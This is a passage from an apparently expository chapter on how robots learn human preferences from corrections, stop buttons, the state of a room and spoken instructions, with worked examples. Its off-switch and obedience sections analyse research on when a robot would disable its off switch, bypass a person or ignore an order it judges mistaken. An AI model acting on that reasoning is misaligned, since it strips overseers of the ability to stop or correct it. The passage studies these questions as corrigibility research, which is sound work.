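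People also react without meaning to tell the robot anything. The EMPATHIC study by Cui and colleagues (2020) treats such facial reactions as evidence, and an earlier system described in Arzate Cruz and Igarashi's survey used facial expressions as criticism of a robot in a maze. The robot can interpret a frown with the same mathematics as a rating, but it also needs a model of how often people frown for other reasons. Suppose the owner frowns at 60 per cent of the routes she considers bad and, because the sun is in her eyes, at 30 per cent of the others. If she frowns when the robot crosses the grass, the probability of a grass weight of −3 only rises from 0.50 to 0.62. If she had said "bad", with her original cutpoints of −5 and −3, it would have risen to 0.94.

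## Corrections, stops and the state of the room

Someone who sees a robot arm carrying her coffee mug too high above the table can push the arm down. Roboticists have usually treated such a push as a disturbance. Under impedance control, the most common way of handling contact with people, the arm behaves as though a spring tied it to its planned trajectory. It yields when she pushes, which protects her, but returns to the plan when she lets go. The mug rises again, so she has to keep pushing until the task is over.

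Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, argue that this throws away information. People usually push a robot because it is doing something wrong, and if the robot was following the best trajectory for its objective, the objective must be wrong too. Their robot therefore changes the weights in its objective in response to the push and replans the rest of the movement during the task. Earlier methods for learning from corrected trajectories improved only the next attempt.

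### From a push to a weight

Under the choice formula, the person has chosen one push from all those she could have given. To calculate how probable that push was, the robot would have to know how well the task could still go after every possible push, under every candidate set of weights. That takes far too long for an arm that has to respond while her hand is on it. Bajcsy and colleagues instead first work out which trajectory the person seems to want, then what that trajectory implies about the weights.

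Suppose the planned trajectory has a fixed start, a fixed goal and five points in between, each 30 centimetres above the table. At the third of these points she pushes the mug down by 15 centimetres. If the robot moved this point and left the others alone, the mug would plunge and leap back up, which is surely not what she meant. The robot spreads the push along the trajectory instead:

ξ_H = ξ_R + μ·A⁻¹·U_H

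Here ξ_R is the robot's planned trajectory and ξ_H is the one it assumes she wants. U_H lists the force she applied at each moment, which is zero except during the push. μ sets how far a given force bends the trajectory. The matrix A ties each point to its neighbours, so moving one drags the others along, while the start and goal stay fixed. In the simplest version of A, the displacement shrinks steadily on either side of the push. The five points drop by 5, 10, 15, 10 and 5 centimetres, to heights of 25, 20, 15, 20 and 25. Bajcsy and colleagues used a version based on acceleration, which makes a rounder bend.

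The robot then compares the features of the two trajectories. If the feature is average height over the five points, it has fallen from 30 to 21. The weights move in the direction of the change:

new weights = old weights + α·(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

where Φ stands for the features of a whole trajectory and α is a learning rate. With α = 0.1 and a height weight that started at 0, the new weight is 0.1 × (−9) = −0.9. Height now costs the robot something, so it replans and carries the mug lower for the rest of the way, including over stretches of table she never pushed it towards. It repeats these steps at every moment that she is pushing.

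The update looks like a rule of thumb, but Bajcsy and colleagues derive it from the choice formula. They assume that the person favours trajectories with a high true reward but dislikes effort, so the probability of ξ_H grows with its reward and shrinks with its squared distance from ξ_R. A push therefore doesn't have to produce the ideal trajectory. The sum over all the trajectories she might have wanted is intractable, and they replace it with an approximation around the robot's current plan. The prior is a bell curve centred on the initial weights. Finding the most probable weights then means maximising

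w·(total change in features so far) − |w − w₀|² / 2α

where w₀ stands for the initial weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update rule. So α has a meaning: it is the variance of the prior, and a large α means that the robot had little faith in its initial weights.

The derivation also shows that the robot keeps only its best guess at the weights, without any measure of how sure it is. It plans as if it were about to learn the true weights at the next moment, so it never acts just to find out what the person wants. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) measured part of the effect of these simplifications in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, a longer treatment of the same method. They used a simulation small enough for the robot to keep track of its probabilities over the weights. When the simulated person behaved as the model assumes, the robot with full probabilities had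 a normalised reward loss of 0.55, compared with 0.62 for the robot with a single best guess. Both did far better than a robot under impedance control.

Another simulation in the same paper tests whether a robot needs to learn, since it could instead adopt the bent trajectory as its new plan and leave its weights unchanged. The robot was carrying coffee over a laptop, and the person wanted it to go around. A robot that only bent its trajectory needed more corrections, because each push fixed just one stretch of the route. A robot that learned from the same bends avoided the laptop on its own after four corrections. A learned weight also applies in places the person has not corrected, so if she pushes the mug closer to one table, the robot will carry it closer to the next one as well.

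### Ten people and a robot arm

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method on ten people from the Berkeley community, all with technical backgrounds. In three tasks, a seven-jointed arm carried a cup, starting each task with a wrong objective that made it ignore the cup's tilt, carry the cup too high, or move it over a laptop. Each person attempted every task twice with the learning robot and twice with the robot under impedance control. The researchers chose the true objective themselves and showed each person the desired trajectory beforehand, because they could not observe what people privately wanted.

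People pushed the learning robot with significantly less force and for less time, and its movements came closer to the desired ones (p < 0.0001 for all three). On a seven-point scale, the learning robot averaged 5.10 for understanding the task and the other robot averaged 1.70. For working together, they averaged 4.80 and 1.80. But people found the learning robot no easier to predict. One person said that after a hard enough push it "would seem to fall into another mode" and then do things correctly.

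The differences are large for a study of ten people, but the rival robot could not learn, so any method that kept the correction for the rest of the task would have had an advantage. The learning robot also knew in advance which features mattered, and there were only two, its speed and the one that was wrong, whereas a push in a kitchen changes many things at once.

### What did she mean to change?

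Someone who pulls a mug down towards the table may also pull it towards herself by accident. The update rule changes every weight whose feature moved, so the robot learns both that she likes the mug low and that she likes it near her, and she then has to correct the second lesson. Losey and colleagues describe updating only the weight of the feature that the push changed most. They simulated a person whose corrections were noisy and tended to drag the robot towards her body. She had to correct the robot during an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated all the weights, and 3.56 when it updated one at a time. With a simulated person who corrected perfectly, the two robots behaved identically. The method assumes that people fix one thing at a time, so if someone wants to change two, the robot needs a second push to learn the other.

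Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, address the same ambiguity by having the robot track its uncertainty. In their example, a person pushes a coffee-carrying arm away from her laptop, and the push also moves it away from a nearby table. A robot with a single best guess concludes that it should avoid both, but she may want the coffee to travel over the table. The robot should instead conclude that she probably wants the coffee kept away from the laptop, and stay uncertain about the table.

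They get there with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity through noisy measurements, which updates an estimate and its uncertainty together. The update rule keeps its form, except that a matrix called the gain replaces the learning rate α. In the simplest case, where each weight affects only its own feature and does so one for one,

gain = P / (P + N)

where P is the variance of the robot's estimate of that weight and N is the variance of the noise in the person's corrections. With N = 1, a weight with a variance of 1 has a gain of 0.50, so the robot moves its estimate halfway towards what the correction suggests. A weight with a variance of 0.01 has a gain of about 0.01 and hardly moves. A clumsy push can therefore no longer overturn something the robot has already learned well.

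The robot can calculate in advance how much a correction will reduce its uncertainty, because in this method the reduction depends on the scene and not on what the person does. It can therefore choose scenes it will learn from. If the laptop is far from the robot's planned trajectory, no small correction will affect how close the robot comes to it, so the robot learns nothing about the laptop. If the robot is unsure about the table, it learns more by starting near the table. Once nobody is there to correct it, the robot can avoid whatever it is still unsure about.

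In simulations with 48 scenes, the robots with a Kalman filter learned faster than the one with a single learning rate. Choosing the scenes helped most when the robot already knew one weight well and the other poorly. Losey and O'Malley deliberately broke the filter's assumption about noise by having the simulated person move only one point of the trajectory at a time. That is a fair test of robustness, but they did not try the method on people.

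### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

A robot can keep track of ambiguity without being able to resolve it. If the laptop and a cup always stand side by side, every push away from one is also a push away from the other, so the robot cannot learn from pushes alone which object the person cares about. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) proposes that the person rearrange the scene instead of pushing the arm. The robot repeats the same motion while she moves objects, until she finds the motion acceptable. For example, the garden's owner could move a pot of seedlings out of the robot's way and let it keep to its route. The robot's path, speed and posture have not changed, so only the object she moved can explain why she is now satisfied.

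The method learns a feature rather than a weight. The person provides traces, each running from a situation where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, such as a laptop sliding out from under the arm. A neural network learns to give values that fall along each trace, using the Bradley-Terry formula for comparisons. The version that worked most consistently describes a scene by the position of the robot's hand relative to each object. Sliding the laptop to the left then has the same effect on the hand's position relative to the laptop as moving the hand to the right, but moving the hand also changes its position relative to every other object.

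Ngui and colleagues tested this with a cup next to the laptop that the robot did not need to avoid. None of their networks learned from movements of the arm that only the laptop mattered, and all of them marked the area around both objects as bad. The version with relative positions learned something close to the truth from movements of the laptop, but two other versions, which work out the relations between objects for themselves, marked too wide an area. Those two did better in another test, where the robot had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. That test used movements of the arm, along with examples in which the cup was closed and the person had no preference.

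The researchers made all the traces themselves, so nobody knows yet whether untrained people would think of moving the laptop, or would move only the laptop. If they tidied up other things too, the traces would be ambiguous again. The setting is also still virtual, so swapping a full cup for an empty one takes no effort and a robot can hover over a laptop without risk.

### The moment she steps in

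The methods so far ignore when a correction happens. If the owner lets the robot roll for ten seconds before grabbing it, she presumably found the first nine seconds tolerable. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, turn both the content and the timing of a correction into comparisons. For the content, they assume the person prefers the corrected trajectory to the continuation the robot had planned. They also cut both into 30 matching moments and compare them moment by moment. For the timing, they try two assumptions. One is that the person sees the robot's behaviour get steadily worse until she steps in, so she prefers each moment to the next. The other is that she sees it improve, peak and then get worse.

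The data are 876 corrections by 120 people who watched a robot arm pick up and put down objects. Nobody can observe what these people truly valued, so Wang and Fitzgerald test the learned values against where each person wanted the object to go and how many seconds remained before the person stepped in, both of which can be observed.

Comparing moment by moment was far better for finding the goal than a single comparison of whole trajectories. In the runs used to choose between versions, its average error, measured as the distance between two probability distributions (0 is perfect), was 0.07, against 0.70. The timing comparisons were better for predicting when the next intervention would come. With the assumption of steady decline, they were off by 0.94 seconds on average, compared with 1.18 for the moment-by-moment comparisons of content. The more elaborate assumption of a peak and then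 a drop did worse than steady decline on both tests. A combination of content and timing did well on both, though not significantly better than the best single method on either. It also did well on people whose corrections were not in the training data.

This is much more human data than the other work on corrections has, and it supports the idea that timing carries information. It is weaker evidence that the method recovers what people want, because the training used the true goal of each task as well as the comparisons, and Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used the learned values to control a robot.

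### Pressing stop

With an off switch, a person chooses only when to press it. Jeon and colleagues' framework treats a press as a choice to freeze the robot rather than let it continue. Suppose the garden robot is about to cross the grass by route B and reaching the gate is worth 4 points. If the grass weight is −3, continuing is worth −6 + 4 = −2. If the weight is −1, continuing is worth 2. Freezing is worth 0 in both cases. At β = 1, the owner presses the switch with probability 0.88 if the weight is −3 and 0.12 if it is −1, so a press raises the probability that the weight is −3 from 0.50 to 0.88. If she is watching and doesn't press the switch, that probability falls from 0.50 to 0.12.

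In this model, the owner's choice depends only on what happens next. Once the robot has taken the first of its two steps on the grass, that step counts equally against freezing and going on, so it cancels out. Even with a grass weight of −3, going on is now better than freezing by 1 point, because the gate is only one step away. The model therefore gives a probability of only 0.27 that the owner presses the switch. A real owner who finds a robot in the middle of her lawn might well be more likely to press the switch than she was before the robot set off.

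*MAVRL* has a model that fits her better. It adds up the robot's regret, or shortfall from the best available action, over the steps of the run, and the chance of a stop grows with the total:

chance of a stop at step τ = 1 − exp(−λ · Σ ρ^(τ−t) · shortfallₜ)

The sum runs over all steps t up to τ. A larger λ means a less forgiving person. ρ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly old mistakes fade from her memory; at ρ = 1 they never do. The whole expression gives the chance that she presses the switch at step τ if she has not pressed it before. To get the probability that her first press comes at step τ, the robot multiplies this by the chance that she did not press the switch at any earlier step.

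If the grass weight is −3, the robot's first step onto the lawn commits it to a route worth −6 instead of the path's −4, a shortfall of 2. With λ = 0.5, the chance that she stops it is 1 − e⁻¹ = 0.63. The second step adds no shortfall, because the quickest way off the lawn is then straight ahead. The chance of a stop at that step is again 0.63 if she never forgets, and 0.39 if ρ = 0.5. Letting a run finish is also evidence. If the weight is −3 and she never forgets, she lets both steps pass with probability 0.14, so an uninterrupted run lowers the probability of −3 from 0.50 to 0.12.

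Under this formula, a robot that takes the best route is never stopped. If the grass weight is −1, route B is the best route, so the shortfall and the chance of a stop are both zero. A single press would then count as proof that the weight is −3, even if the owner had leaned on the switch by accident. Allowing for a small chance of a false alarm at every step would fix this, just as Christiano and colleagues allowed for random answers to comparisons. *MAVRL* does not test how people actually use a stop button, because its stops come from simulated people.

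### Will the robot leave the switch alone?

All of this assumes that the switch still works when she reaches for it. A robot that maximises a fixed objective has a reason to stop the switch from working, because it will fail at its task if someone turns it off. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The robot would have this reason even without an instinct for self-preservation.

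*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a robot would leave its off switch alone. The robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once and bypass the person, for example by disabling the switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot wants whatever is best for the person, but only she knows what the action is worth to her.

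Suppose an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits and the human judges perfectly, she allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is 4 more than acting at once. If she presses the off switch, the robot learns that the action would have been worth −10 to her, so it has a reason to defer to her even if it does not value obedience and is not indifferent to being switched off.

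Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If U is the value of the action, waiting for a perfect judge is worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than the value of the better alternative, acting at once or switching off. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. This is a version of the familiar result in decision theory that free information never hurts someone who can choose whether to use it.

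The gain depends on her judgement. If she gets the decision wrong with probability e, she blocks some good actions and lets some bad ones through, and waiting is worth 6 − 10e. At e = 0.4 that is 2, the same as acting at once, and the advantage of waiting has vanished. How much error the robot can tolerate depends on how sure it is already:

| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a perfect judge | Wait for someone who errs 10% of the time | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
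|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 40% |
| 0.90 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 1% |
| 1.00 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0% |

With these payoffs, the robot should wait as long as the human's error rate is lower than the probability it assigns to the action being bad.

A robot that is certain of its reward is in the bottom row. If it is sure that the action is worth +10, a perfect judge would only tell it to do what it already planned to do, and an imperfect one would sometimes stop it for no reason. Waiting can't help and may hurt, so the robot bypasses her. A robot that takes its written reward as the truth is in this position even if that reward is wrong.

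Uncertainty is not enough by itself; the person's choice must also depend on what the action is worth. If lightning hit the switch half the time, waiting would be worth half of 2, and the robot would do better to protect the switch from lightning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Putting a big red off switch within the child's reach would be irresponsible, because the car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving.

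Another case is a person who follows the choice formula and so errs mainly when little is at stake. With 10 points at stake and β = 1, she would make the wrong decision about once in 22,000 times, and β would have to fall to about 0.04 before she erred 40 per cent of the time. Much of the apparent strength of the case for waiting comes from the assumption that high stakes make people reliable. Someone with a second to decide whether to stop a robot arm may choose badly even when a lot is at stake.

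Later papers restate the game without changing this picture much. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) puts it in the standard form for games with incomplete information, where the worth of the action is first drawn at random from a distribution that both players know. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person first communicates her preferences, and the robot uses them to estimate what its action is worth to her. With a fully rational person, the robot never disables its switch. With a person of limited rationality, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. The paper concludes that nobody should build such systems on learning methods that ignore uncertainty. But uncertainty is not sufficient, because the robot in the row for 0.90 is uncertain and would still bypass a person who errs 15 per cent of the time.

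### Should it obey?

In the off-switch game, a robot that waits for the human's answer has to accept it. A robot that could hear the answer and then decide for itself would sometimes ignore it. Suppose, in the example where the action has a 0.6 probability of being good and 0.4 of being bad, that the human errs 45 per cent of the time. After she presses the switch, the probability that the action is good is still 0.55, and going ahead is worth about 1 point on average.

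*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) uses this to argue against literal obedience. People sometimes give orders that do not serve their own preferences. The paper shows that if a person is not perfectly rational, a robot that infers her preferences and acts on them can always do better than one that carries out each order as given. Suppose the garden's owner has sent the robot along the dirt path nine times and on the tenth morning orders it across the grass. At β = 1, the ten orders together favour a grass weight of −3 over −1 by about nine million to one. The robot would treat the tenth order as a mistake and keep to the path.

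It may have been a lapse, or the path may be icy that morning and the robot may have no feature for ice. Milli and colleagues show that the robot performs worse when it is wrong about what the person cares about or how rational she is. They study how a robot could begin to detect such errors, and suggest that it decide for itself when to obey but lean towards obedience.

The off-switch example shows when a robot loses little by leaning toward obedience. Suppose the robot believes that she errs 45 per cent of the time when she really errs 5 per cent of the time. It acts at once and gets 2 points, when waiting would have been worth 5.5. If it makes the opposite mistake, it waits and gets 1.5 instead of 2. So it loses 3.5 points by wrongly ignoring her and half a point by wrongly obeying her. For a robot that is 90 per cent sure of its action, however, wrongly obeying is the worse mistake. It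 loses 1 point if it ignores a perfect judge and 4 if it obeys someone who answers at random. A designer who wants that robot to obey anyway has to doubt the 90 per cent, and has good reason to, because the figure comes from the same model of the person that may be wrong.

### Clues left in the room

A robot can learn something about what people want from the state of a room, before anyone has pushed it, stopped it or spoken to it. Suppose a pale carpet lies between the door and a desk that someone uses. The shortest way to the desk is across the carpet, but there are no footprints on it. The person has probably been walking around the edge, and a robot with wet wheels should do the same.

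Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this into a method. Their starting point is that people forget to mention preferences that their surroundings already satisfy. Nobody tells a robot to leave a vase standing, because the vase is standing. But it stands there partly because people have taken care not to knock it over, and the robot can work backwards from the state of the room to the care:

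P(state | r) = Σ P(past | r)

The sum includes every past that would have left the room as the robot found it. The probability of each past comes from a model of a person who acts approximately optimally for the true reward r. Bayes' rule then turns the sum into a posterior over rewards.

The robot can make the same inference in the garden without seeing the owner walk. Suppose it finds the lawn unmarked, and knows that she has walked to the gate three times since the grass was last cut and that any crossing of the lawn would still show. She must have taken the dirt path all three times. At β = 1, the probability of this is 0.88³ = 0.68 if the grass weight is −3, and 0.12³ = 0.002 if it is −1. The probability of −3 therefore rises from 0.50 to 0.998.

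If the robot finds one track across the lawn, she could have crossed on any of the three walks. The robot adds the probabilities of these three possibilities, which total 0.28 for a weight of −3 and 0.04 for −1, and calculates a probability of 0.88 that the weight is −3.

The answer depends heavily on which pasts the robot considers. If there is an even chance that she has been away since the grass was cut, her absence could explain the unmarked lawn equally well under both weights, so the probability of −3 rises only to 0.63. Similarly, an untouched carpet in a room nobody uses gives the robot no evidence about her preferences.

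Shah and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds. In one, the written reward covers only reaching a door, and the shortest route goes through a vase. The robot infers from the intact vase that the person had been walking around it, and goes around it too. In another, the robot is given no task but finds apples in a basket. Since someone must have put them there, it infers that the person wants apples in the basket and begins to collect more. The method failed when the vase stood too far away for the person to have reached it in the time available, as the garden example suggests it should. The vase's survival was then no evidence of her wishes, and the robot broke it.

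These worlds were small enough for the robot to sum over every possible past, and it had an exact model of how each action would change them. Real rooms are harder because many states have causes other than preference. Dust on a shelf doesn't mean somebody wants it there, but the method can only discount the dust if its model of the person includes the effort of cleaning.

Shah and colleagues give more weight to more probable pasts. Jeon and colleagues' version weights all pasts equally, so a past in which the owner climbed over the furniture to cross the room counts as much as one in which she walked around the carpet.

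## Commands and descriptions in words

A person can tell a robot in words what she has in mind, whereas a robot that reads only her footprints or pushes has to guess. "Keep off the grass" picks out one feature of the garden from dozens, and she can say it before the robot starts work. But a sentence usually leaves a lot unsaid. To use it as evidence about the true objective, the robot has to work out which trajectories fit the words, and then infer why the person chose these words over others.

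### Which trajectories fit the words?

Suppose a delivery robot is standing at the garden gate with a parcel. It can take the dirt route to the door, take the grass route, or stay put. The owner calls out "keep off the grass". She could also have said "stay put" or "go to the door". The robot knows that she wants it either to take the dirt route or to stay put. The outcome she wants is worth 2 points and the others are worth 0.

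The first step is the grounding. Under Jeon and colleagues' rule for commands, each sentence is worth the average of the trajectories that fit it:

| She says | Trajectories that fit | Worth if she wants delivery | Worth if she wants stillness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep off the grass" | Dirt route, staying put | 1 | 1 |
| "Stay put" | Staying put | 0 | 2 |
| "Go to the door" | Dirt route, grass route | 1 | 0 |

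This table is easy to fill in by hand for three trajectories, but the task is much harder for a real garden because the robot has to learn what counts as grass and whether one wheel on the edge of the lawn breaks the rule.

A literal reading stops after this step. It rules out the grass route and treats everything else as equally acceptable. Both of the owner's possible aims still fit the command, so the robot continues to give each a probability of 50 per cent. The dirt route and staying at the gate are then both worth 1 point on average, so the robot has no reason to move, and staying there all day would satisfy the literal command.

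### Why these words and not others?

A pragmatic reading adds the second step. (In linguistics, pragmatics is the study of how context shapes what people mean by their words.) The robot treats the sentence as a choice from the three she could have said, and applies the same choice formula as for any other behaviour. With β = 1, the probability that she says "keep off the grass" is

e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰ + e¹) = 0.422 if she wants delivery, and

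e¹ / (e¹ + e² + e⁰) = 0.245 if she wants stillness.

The probability that she wants delivery is therefore 0.422 / (0.422 + 0.245) = 0.63. Someone who wanted the robot to stay still would probably have said "stay put", which gets her that, whereas someone who wanted delivery had nothing better to say. The dirt route is now worth 1.27 points on average and staying put is worth 0.73, so the robot sets off along the path. With β = 2, the probability of delivery would be 0.80.

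Jeon and colleagues make the same point with the instruction "Do not go into the water". A robot that never moves complies with it, but a person who wanted the robot to do nothing would have said so.

The robot's conclusion depends on which other sentences it thinks she considered. Adding "take the dirt path" to the list lowers the probability of delivery from 0.63 to 0.47, because each aim now has a sentence that fits it perfectly, so the fact that she didn't say "stay put" no longer favours delivery. As with the two grass routes around the flower bed, the probability changed only because the programmer's list did, and people can say far more things than any programmer can list.

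### The rational speech acts model

Cognitive scientists developed this kind of reasoning to explain how people understand each other. Jeon and colleagues say their treatment of language is equivalent to the rational speech acts model, for which they cite Noah Goodman and Andreas Stuhlmüller's *Knowledge and implicature* (2013). The model has three layers. A literal listener knows only what words conventionally mean. A speaker chooses her words with that listener in mind. A pragmatic listener then infers what she meant from the words she chose.

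Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, illustrate the layers with a standard example. Alice tells Bob that she ate some of the cookies. This is literally true even if she ate them all, but in that case she would have said "all" because it is more precise. Bob therefore concludes that there are cookies left.

The rational speech acts model matches the robot's reasoning only in a broad sense, because the speakers in the two models usually want different things. In most versions of the rational speech acts model, the speaker wants to be informative, which means getting the literal listener to assign a high probability to the truth. In Jeon and colleagues' version, she wants the robot to do something with a high reward. In the garden example, if the owner only wants to inform the robot, "go to the door" is as clear a sign that she wants delivery as "stay put"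 is that she wants stillness, so her choice of a vaguer sentence favours neither aim and the probability of delivery stays at 0.50. It rises to 0.63 only if she cares about what the robot does next, because a robot that hears "go to the door" may drive across the lawn.

### Orders for today, descriptions for tomorrow

"Take the dirt path" tells the robot what to do. "I hate wheel marks on my lawn" tells it something about the reward. Sumers and colleagues call these an instruction and a description, and ask when a helpful speaker should use which. Their answer depends on the horizon H, the number of situations in which the listener will act on what she said. They assume that she can see only the first. The average reward that follows from a sentence is then

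(1/H) · reward in the present situation + (1 − 1/H) · average reward in future situations

One study of commands and descriptions uses a game about mushrooms. Green adds 2 points to a mushroom's value and blue subtracts 2. Spots add 1 and stripes subtract 1. Being red or having a solid pattern doesn't change the value. A guide knows these values and sends one message to a tourist, who picks one mushroom from each patch he visits.

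Suppose the first patch has a spotted green mushroom, a striped green one and a solid red one. If the guide says "take the spotted green mushroom", the tourist gets 3 points. If she says "green is worth 2", he picks one of the two green mushrooms and gets 2 points on average. The order is better here because it specifies which mushroom to take, while the description gives the value of only one feature.

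The order is less useful at later patches. Each patch has three of the nine kinds of mushroom, so the spotted green one turns up only a third of the time. When it is missing, a tourist who takes the order literally picks at random. The order is therefore worth 0.75 points on average. The description is worth more, 1.28 points, because about three patches in four have something green.

| Patches the tourist will visit | Average per patch after the order | Average per patch after the description |
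|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.88 | 1.64 |
| 4 | 1.31 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 1.35 |

Commands gain a further advantage over descriptions when there are more options. A well-chosen description can often single out the best mushroom in a patch of three, but often can't in a patch of nine.

Sumers and colleagues then had people play the guide. The 99 participants who passed the comprehension and attention checks each advised 28 tourists who would visit one, two or four patches. The guides mostly gave instructions when the tourist was visiting one patch and descriptions when he was visiting more. So people adapt what they say to how long the listener will be on his own, at least when they pick messages from a menu and know every value exactly.

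### What a listener can learn from an order

A listener can still learn something useful for later choices from an order by asking why someone gave it. If the guide says to take the spotted green mushroom when a striped green one is also there, she probably prefers spots to stripes. The listener can also infer from the kind of message how far ahead she was thinking. An order suggests that she was thinking only of this patch, so he should be careful about generalising from it, while a description suggests that she had later patches in mind.

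Sumers and colleagues tested this on the 2,772 messages from their guides. They measured how many points a listener would earn per future patch after hearing one message. A listener who knew every value would earn 1.75.

| Listener | Points per future patch |
|---|---|
| Takes the message literally | 0.79 |
| Pragmatic, assumes the guide thinks of one patch | 0.83 |
| Pragmatic, assumes the guide thinks of four patches | 0.91 |
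| Pragmatic, infers how many patches she has in mind | 0.94 |

All of the gain came from orders. On those, the pragmatic listener that inferred the horizon earned 0.42 points more than the literal one. On descriptions it earned 0.07 points less, because its model assumed that the guide would say whatever steered the tourist best, even if it was false. Under that assumption, a guide may well say that spots are worth 2 when they are worth 1, so the listener didn't fully trust the number. But the guides nearly always told the truth, so the literal listener did better by believing them.

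The literal listener is also a weak baseline for orders, because it ignores them once the mushroom is out of sight. Much of the 0.42 gain therefore comes from learning anything at all about the reward from an order, not specifically from reasoning about alternative messages.

### Most sentences do both

Outside experiments with menus, people mix commands and descriptions. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, give the example of a traveller who says "I'd like the JetBlue flight". The sentence picks out a flight, which may happen to be expensive. A program that uses only the choice of flight as evidence may infer that she likes expensive JetBlue flights. But she called it the JetBlue flight, not the expensive one, which suggests that the airline mattered more to her than the price.

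Their model gives the traveller two reasons to choose a sentence u when her reward is r:

P(u | r) = α · P(u as a way to get the right flight now) + (1 − α) · P(u as a description of r)

At α = 1 she cares only about the current booking, and at α = 0 she only describes her preferences. Lin and colleagues set α to 0.5. For the first term, the program finds the best flight under r, then estimates how likely she would be to use these words for that flight. The second term links the words directly to the reward. Both rely on neural networks trained on examples of what people said. Since the program can't consider every possible sentence, it compares hers with a fixed set of short sentences from the training data.

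To collect the examples, Lin and colleagues paired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. One played a traveller with secret preferences over eight features of a flight, such as its price and airline. The other played an assistant who had to choose the best flight for her from three new options in each of six rounds. The assistant could ask for a description of the flight she wanted, but earned more for choosing correctly without one. The pairs produced 2,568 messages in 813 games.

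The researchers then gave their models the messages and had them choose a flight from each of 1,000 new sets of three. The combined model chose the best flight 59.1 per cent of the time, compared with 57.8 per cent for the model that used only the descriptive term and 52.8 per cent for the one that used only the choice of flight. Guessing would score 33 per cent, and a program given three of the eight preferences exactly and no information about the rest would score 60.2 per cent.

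Most of the improvement over the standard approach, which infers an action from the words and then a reward from the action, comes from using the wording itself as evidence about the reward. The choice of flight adds only 1.3 points, though it adds more as a conversation goes on, because people keep mentioning the same few strong preferences while each new flight they pick gives some information about all eight features. The test used the 91 games in which the players had communicated best, so a typical customer would probably be harder to understand.

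A fixed α deals only crudely with a real ambiguity. When someone says "i like the cheap jetblue flight", she may love JetBlue, or she may mention it only because that is the quickest way to identify which cheap flight she means. Lin and colleagues found that accuracy would rise to 62.9 per cent if the better of the two simple models could always be chosen in each round. A program that could tell the two uses apart would therefore do better than one with a fixed α.

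People also comment on what a robot has already done. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020) considers an owner who finds her robot charging in the kitchen and says "You should have gone to the living room", or says that she dislikes finding it there. The robot can't carry out either remark as a command, because the first concerns the past and the second doesn't mention an action. The paper's method identifies which behaviour or feature the remark is about and whether the speaker sounds pleased, then raises or lowers the reward accordingly.

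### Letting a language model judge the sentence

Large language models have made grounding much easier because they can connect phrases such as "this door" or "the forks and knives" to objects in a scene without task-specific training. The job given to the model determines how much uncertainty about the speaker's meaning remains.

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) uses the language model only to supply probabilities. A robot helps a person in a grid world where gems lie behind locked doors and each key opens doors of its own colour. For every gem she might want, the program works out a joint plan for her and the robot, then considers short commands that would summarise the next important steps either of them would take. The language model estimates how likely she would be to express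 each command in the words she used. The program multiplies this by the probability of her movements so far, which it computes with a version of the choice formula, to get a posterior over the gems.

Suppose a person asks a robot for a red key when there are three. If she has been walking towards the yellow gem, only one of the red keys may be useful to her, so the robot fetches that one. If she asks for one red key but her route has two red doors, the robot brings two keys. If she asks it to unlock a red door without showing which one, it can choose the door that leads to both gems she may want.

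When the robot infers what a person wants, it must leave out its own behaviour. Suppose the robot has stood still so far. If it treated this as part of her plan for them both, it would infer that she wants a gem she can reach without help, and would keep standing still. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore count only the person's actions and words as evidence.

They tested the program on 30 problems with gems and 25 in a simulated household. In the gem problems, it gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74. The average was 0.55 when it used only her words and 0.31 when it used only her movements. A hundred people who judged the same kind of problems averaged 0.67. A robot that interpreted the words literally and carried them out as efficiently as possible took about 1.5 times as long to achieve her goal. GPT-4V, a language model that can interpret images, gave the true goal a probability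 of only 0.29, but it dates from 2023 and was given a still picture, while people saw an animation.

These figures come from favourable conditions. The researchers designed the problems around ambiguities of this kind, and the simulated person followed the kind of joint plan that the program assumes. The program also evaluates every possible goal and plan one by one, which is impossible in a large environment.

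Its robot keeps the whole posterior and minimises the average cost over all the goals still possible, but it never asks her what she meant. It could use the posterior to work out when a question is worthwhile. In the garden example, the robot that thinks delivery is 63 per cent likely expects 1.27 points if it sets off, and 2 points if it first asks and gets a reliable answer. Asking is therefore worth up to 0.73 points to this robot, but nothing to one that has already settled on delivery, as in the off-switch game.

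### Letting a language model adjust the weights

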